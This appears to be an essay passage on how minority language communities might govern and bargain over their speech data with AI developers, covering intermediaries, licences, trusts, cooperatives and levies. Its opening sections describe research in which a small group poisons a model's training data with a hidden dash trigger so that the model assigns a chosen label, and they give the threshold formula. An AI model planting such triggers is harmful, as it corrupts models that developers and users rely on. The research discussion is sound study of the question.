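Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group must be for coordinated changes to training data to succeed. Using almost 30,000 résumés from a website for freelancers, they trained a language model to tag each one with up to ten computing skills. They simulated a group that put an unusual dash after every 20 words of its members' résumés and changed the skill listed for them to one it had chosen. The group succeeded if the model then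 gave that skill to any résumé containing the dashes. It needed to alter fewer than 125 of 25,000 résumés, or less than 0.5 per cent.

Influencing the model was harder when members could change a résumé's text but not its listed skill. They then had to alter about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the chosen skill, which was 1 to 5 per cent of the whole dataset, and still could not reliably make that skill the model's first choice.

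The mathematics explains why so few résumés can be enough. If the company's model fits its data perfectly and members can change both text and label, then in the worst case

success rate ≥ 1 − ((1 − *a*) / *a*) × *u*

where *a* is the group's share of the data and *u* is how often its signal appears in everyone else's. Suppose the group supplies 0.2 per cent of the data, the same as the Māori share of Whisper's. If the signal appears in 1 in 10,000 of the other examples, the group will succeed at least 95 per cent of the time. If it appears in 1 in 100, the formula guarantees nothing. A small group can control what a model learns about something rare, because little other data contradicts it.

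*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) adds that the number of people in the group matters as well as its share of the platform's users, so larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

These results are less helpful to a language community than they seem. The group succeeds by altering data, but a steward who altered recordings would damage an archive that the community's children learn from. Withholding all Māori audio would cost Whisper most of its ability in Māori but almost none of its ability in English, so the community's leverage depends on how much the developer cares about Māori. If a transcription company earns $100 million a year, including $50,000 from Māori customers, withholding all the audio threatens about $50,000 of that revenue.

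A large customer could change that. If New Zealand's education ministry bought only software that had passed Te Hiku Media's tests, a contract worth millions could depend on the station's cooperation.

Communities could also strike together. Fifty of them with 1,381 hours of audio each would hold about a tenth as much as Whisper was trained on. But each would be tempted to let the others do the work. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model in which members give something up to join and outsiders still get part of the benefit. Suppose each member gives up 0.2 units and outsiders get 60 per cent of whatever the group achieves. If the group achieves 0.4, a member ends up with 0.2 and an outsider with 0.24, so staying out is better. Joining becomes worthwhile only when the group achieves more than 0.5. Someone therefore has to subsidise the early members, for instance by paying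 their legal costs.

### Learning the language from something else

Even a complete data strike fails if the developer can get data in the language elsewhere. Scripture is a common source because missionaries have translated and recorded it in many languages. Meta trained MMS, the speech recogniser that Lelapa later fine-tuned for isiXhosa, largely on readings of the New Testament. The readings averaged about 32 hours per language across more than 1,100 languages.

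Developers can also use public video, as OpenAI may have done for Whisper, or start from a model of a related language. But *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* notes that religious texts and government proceedings cover a narrow range of subjects. A model trained on the Gospels, for example, may transcribe sermons well but everyday conversation badly. The paper also notes that between 2014 and 2018 researchers often tested their systems without native speakers, which made progress look better than it was.

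Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In an early test in 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then asked them to translate. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters matched a correct version. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner.

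Seth Aycock and colleagues then found that nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. A community that wants to keep some leverage should therefore worry more about publishing thousands of translated sentences than about a linguist describing its language's grammar.

In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a speech recognition system that covers more than 1,600 languages, about 500 of which no speech recogniser had handled before. Users can extend it to a new language with a few recordings and transcripts. Meta got some of its data by paying speakers through local organisations, so a developer that can't get an archive's recordings may commission new ones. Google has been doing this on a much larger scale, funding the collection of more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India (Pollard, 2026,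 *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*).

Language coverage is still very uneven. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, published in May 2026, reports that at least 150 of Africa's 2,144 languages have some speech recognition, but only 20 are served by a regional language model. Written data is scarcer still. According to Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), only 0.057 per cent of pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers use, are in an African language. That would be about 1.1 million pages in an archive of 2 billion. Common Crawl recognises only 28 African languages, so a developer would find few or no pages labelled for most of the others.

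The cost of a substitute also limits what a community can charge. If a developer could record and transcribe 200 hours of new speech for $150 an hour, it would have little reason to pay more than $30,000 for the invented community's archive. This limit doesn't apply to material nobody can record again, such as the speech of elders born in the 1890s.

Communities can also judge whether a model is any good, an ability that is harder to replace than recordings. Qualified evaluators are extremely scarce for many languages, and developers need them more as models produce longer and freer text. CODI, a coalition that works on multilingual access to the internet, makes a related point in *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*, writing, "Translation is not representation." A steward could offer a developer a year of testing by fluent speakers if the developer accepts the community's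 rules. This works only with a developer that cares about quality, and some will be content with a model that merely sounds fluent to outsiders.

### Ten thousand contracts

Suppose 20 developers each want data from 500 communities. If every developer signs with every community, they need 20 × 500 = 10,000 contracts. If all of them sign with one intermediary instead, they need 20 + 500 = 520. If each contract takes each side 20 hours of work, a community would spend 400 hours on contracts with all 20 developers, or 20 hours on one with the intermediary.

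| Arrangement | Contracts | Hours for each community | Hours for each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer signs with every community | 10,000 | 400 | 10,000 |
| One intermediary | 520 | 20 | 20 |
| Five regional intermediaries, each dealing with 100 communities and all 20 developers | 600 | 20 | 100 |

Four hundred hours is ten weeks of full-time work, which few language committees could manage. Five regional bodies would need only 80 more contracts than a single one. The extra contracts are worth it because no one organisation would control everything, and a community that disliked its intermediary might be able to move to another.

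An intermediary reduces the number of decisions only if it can agree to terms without going back to the communities. If each of the 500 communities insists on approving each of the 20 deals, there are fewer contracts but still 10,000 decisions. The communities could instead give standing instructions, such as "yes to captions, no to voice imitation, ask us about anything else". If 5 per cent of the decisions fell outside those instructions, the intermediary would ask 500 questions instead of 10,000.

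Terms have to become more alike as well. A developer with one contract and 500 different sets of conditions attached would still have to read them all. Many data providers already choose standard terms. Of 12 datasets displayed on Mozilla Data Collective's homepage in April 2026, seven had Creative Commons licences and one had NOODL. Mozilla Data Collective's *NaijaVoices (Lanfrica Labs)* page lists six datasets in Nigerian languages, all under the same non-commercial Creative Commons licence. Using the same licence is easier for developers, but that licence would not contain a rule about dead elders.

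### One model, many rules

Contracts can give each community its own terms, but a general model may be subject to all of them at once. The invented community forbids imitation of its dead elders, while a second community might want to hear its ancestors' voices at a yearly remembrance day. If one company's model serves both, its developer has to decide whose rule applies.

If one community forbids a shared model to imitate its dead elders and another allows imitation of its own, the developer has to choose which rule to apply. It could apply the strictest rule everywhere, which is simple but lets one community limit all the others. It could apply the rule of the user's community, but then a member of the second community could have the model imitate the first community's elders. The best solution is probably to apply the rule of the community whose elder is being imitated. The developer would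 need samples of the elders' voices to recognise them, though, and some families might refuse to supply them.

Community control fails when two communities claim the same material but want different rules for it. Two tribes might share a ceremonial text that one has published and the other considers secret. A model that has learned the text can't contain it for one tribe and not the other. The developer could block the text in its general service and let the tribe that published it run a separate version without the block, but that tribe would reasonably object that it had lost control of its own publication.

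There is little direct evidence about such conflicts. The closest research extends the work on coordinated changes to data. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) presents a theory in which the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how closely their values align. In experiments published the same year, Aditya Karan and colleagues had two groups try to influence the same system. The second group could make the first up to 75 per cent less effective, even when neither meant to interfere. Those groups altered training data, whereas communities would normally ask a developer to follow written rules. Still, the results are a reason to retest a model after adding another community's rules, since training it to refuse one request may change how it handles others.

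Requiring every community to agree would make matters worse. If each of 500 communities has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposed change, independently of the others, the chance that all accept it is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. Communities should therefore reserve their vetoes for decisions about their own voices, recordings and sacred material, and settle common rules by some kind of vote.

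### What Ostrom and her critics wrote about scale

*Revisiting the Commons* (1999), by Ostrom, Joanna Burger and three other researchers, lists obstacles to applying local lessons to global resources. More participants make it harder to organise, agree on rules and enforce them. Cultural differences make it harder to find shared interests. International agreements usually need every country's consent, so a reluctant country can hold out for special treatment. People also have less time to learn from mistakes when conditions change quickly, as they do in AI.

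Ostrom's eighth design principle is to keep local bodies and join them together for larger tasks. Garrido-Merchán considers this the principle that could turn a local AI commons into a wider system, although he also notes a tension between scale and sustainability. In later work on climate change, Ostrom argued that cities and regions shouldn't wait for a global treaty before acting. By the same reasoning, communities could start with small alliances while larger bodies are still debating their constitutions.

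The geographer David Harvey argued in 2011 that a solution that works for a hundred farmers sharing water in a small river basin can't simply be carried over to a problem such as global warming. He also suspected that people used the word "nested" to avoid admitting that large systems need some hierarchy. Eduardo Araral, a public policy scholar, argued in 2014 that Ostrom's rejection of Hardin holds for small, locally governed commons but may not hold for larger ones.

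The critics have the stronger argument about hierarchy. If 500 communities share an intermediary, someone has to decide which developer it negotiates with first and when to accept an offer. But the *zanjeras* in the Philippines handed over only the work on their dam and kept control of their own finances, so the useful question is how little a community can hand over and still benefit from sharing an intermediary.

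### Mozilla Data Collective

Mozilla Data Collective is the largest working attempt to help communities share data on their own terms. It launched in November 2025 with more than 300 datasets in 286 languages, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective Redefines How AI Data Is Created, Shared* (2025). By May 2026, when the collective became a separate British company, it had more than 600 datasets from over 190 organisations, by Mozilla Foundation's count.

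The platform does several jobs that a small steward would find hard. It hosts the data, requires downloaders to open an account and accept the licence, and reviews each organisation and dataset before accepting it. Since May 2026 it has been introducing a feature that lets uploaders approve or refuse each download request. This lets communities that can't run their own server gate access to their recordings, but once a developer has downloaded them, it has its own copy.

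The platform promises much less help after a breach. Under Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025), the licence is solely between the uploader and the downloader, and the uploader is responsible for enforcing it. The platform may monitor downloaders or take action, but it doesn't have to do either. If the police contractor had got the invented community's recordings through the platform, the community would have to pay for its own lawsuit.

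It could at least ask the platform to suspend the contractor. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Use* (2025) allow the platform to limit, suspend or close an account for breaching a dataset's licence. A user whose account is closed must delete its copies, unless the licence allows it to keep them. Losing access to 600 datasets could deter a developer that would ignore a single community. The terms don't appear to provide for a ban from just one dataset, which would be a useful intermediate step, but an uploader can achieve something similar by refusing that user's future requests. No public record appears to show how often the platform has suspended anyone for breaching a licence.

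Communities also give up some control to use Mozilla's platform. Hosting is exclusive by default, which could stop a community from offering the same dataset elsewhere. An uploader can opt out when submitting the data, but after that must write to Mozilla and "wait for a response". The platform can change its terms, though it promises not to disadvantage uploaders disproportionately without their consent, except where the law requires it. Uploaders also agree to resolve most disputes with Mozilla individually, through arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days. Mozilla's liability to an uploader that has paid it nothing is limited to $100. These terms date from 2025 and may have changed since.

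The founder of Mozilla Data Collective, E.M. Lewis-Jong, says its goal is to encourage transparency and collective bargaining (SiliconANGLE, *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust*, 2026). So far the platform is closer to a market with good rules. Each uploader sets its own price, so two organisations with recordings of the same language can undercut each other. To bargain collectively, they would need to agree on a minimum price or jointly threaten to withhold data. Independent sellers who fix prices together can break competition law, so the communities might first have to form a cooperative or another body that can legally negotiate for them.

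The platform's income is also uncertain. Uploaders keep the whole price they set, and the downloader pays the platform another 5 per cent. A $3,000 sale therefore earns the platform $150. If the platform cost $2 million a year to run, it would need $40 million in annual sales to cover that from fees. Digital Humanities Now's *Resource* (2026) dates the launch of paid datasets to 30 July 2026, and there are no public sales figures yet. The Mozilla Foundation has committed up to $10 million, and the project had used half of that by May. Communities that rely on the platform should keep their own copies of everything in case it closes.

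### Trusts and cooperatives

A data trust goes further than a platform by giving control of the communities' data to a trustee, who has a legal duty to act in their interests and can negotiate with developers on behalf of them all. The communities could sue a trustee who accepted a bad deal in return for a job. But if the trustee honestly believed that a deal was good, a community that disliked it might have no remedy except to leave.

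In a cooperative, the members own the organisation and elect the people who run it. Garrido-Merchán compares data cooperatives to credit unions. Earlier research by the Mozilla Foundation found that countries allow different kinds of cooperative for different purposes, and that democratic control becomes harder as the membership grows. A cooperative of Lakota, Māori and Dholuo speakers would first have to choose one country's law to form under.

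The cooperative would also have to choose a voting system. Suppose its communities have 10 million speakers. If each speaker has one vote, the invented community of 5,000 has 0.05 per cent of the votes, while Dholuo speakers could have nearly half. If each community has one vote, 251 small communities out of 500 could overrule all the large ones. The cooperative could require a majority of both speakers and communities for major decisions, as some federations do. This would protect both small and large communities but make it easier to block changes.

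A trust suits communities that have little time and can find a trustee they have good reason to rely on. A cooperative suits those that want a continuing say and have people willing to attend its meetings. In either case, the founding document could reserve certain decisions for each community, such as whether anyone may imitate its speakers' voices. The trust or cooperative would then negotiate price, security and credit, which communities are more likely to agree on.

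### A levy instead of a licence

Trusts and cooperatives still depend on developers needing their members' data. A levy avoids this problem by charging developers whether or not anyone can prove whose recordings they used.

The Cali Fund applies this idea to genetic data. Companies use DNA sequences from public databases to develop drugs, cosmetics and seeds, and they can rarely say which country's plants or microbes led to a product. The parties to the UN's biodiversity convention therefore created the fund, which opened in February 2025. Larger companies in these industries are expected to pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue, and at least half the money is meant to support Indigenous peoples and local communities. Payment is voluntary unless a country makes it compulsory, and the fund received no money for months.

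Under a compulsory version for AI, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay $10 million a year at 0.1 per cent. Dividing that equally among 500 communities would give each $20,000. If the fund instead divided the money by number of speakers, and the communities had 50 million speakers altogether, the invented community of 5,000 would receive only $1,000. An equal division would do more for small languages, but it would also encourage communities to split in two.

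The levy is the only one of these arrangements that still works when a developer's model has learned a language from scripture or a grammar book. It also weakens local control the most if payment gives the developer permission to use the data. The hypothetical community would receive its $1,000 even if it had never wanted the model, and it could no longer refuse surveillance. Lawmakers could avoid this by treating the levy as compensation for data developers have already taken from the public web, while still requiring permission to use archives that communities keep private.

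### Who pays for the meetings?

All these bodies need people to read proposals, consult their neighbours and vote. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* reports that meaningful participation has been hard to sustain at scale, and that building trust and fair governance takes a lot of time. The people a joint body would invite to its meetings are often the same few speakers who already check transcripts, teach classes and answer researchers' emails.

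Suppose each of the 500 communities sends one delegate to a two-hour meeting every month, and the delegate spends another four hours preparing and reporting back. That is 72 hours a year each, or 36,000 hours in total. Paying delegates $15 an hour would cost $540,000 a year. A platform that charged a 5 per cent fee would have to sell $10.8 million worth of data a year to cover this. If delegates are unpaid, most will be people who can afford to work for free, or whose employer has an interest in the outcome.

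Foundations and technology companies could cover the cost, and some already fund language data. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to improve AI in underrepresented languages. Pollard reports that it aims to reach more than 3 billion people in five years and had not yet decided how to govern itself. Measuring success by the number of people reached favours large languages, because a project for the invented community would add only 5,000. The members also include companies that communities would bargain with, so communities should ask for seats before the coalition sets its rules.

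Including the cost of participation in the price of data would be safer. A joint body could set aside a tenth of every licence fee to pay delegates by the hour, with each community choosing its own delegate. A donor would still have to pay for the first few years, before there were many fees. The donor could pay the whole sum at the start so that it couldn't threaten to stop paying if the delegates turned down a developer it liked.
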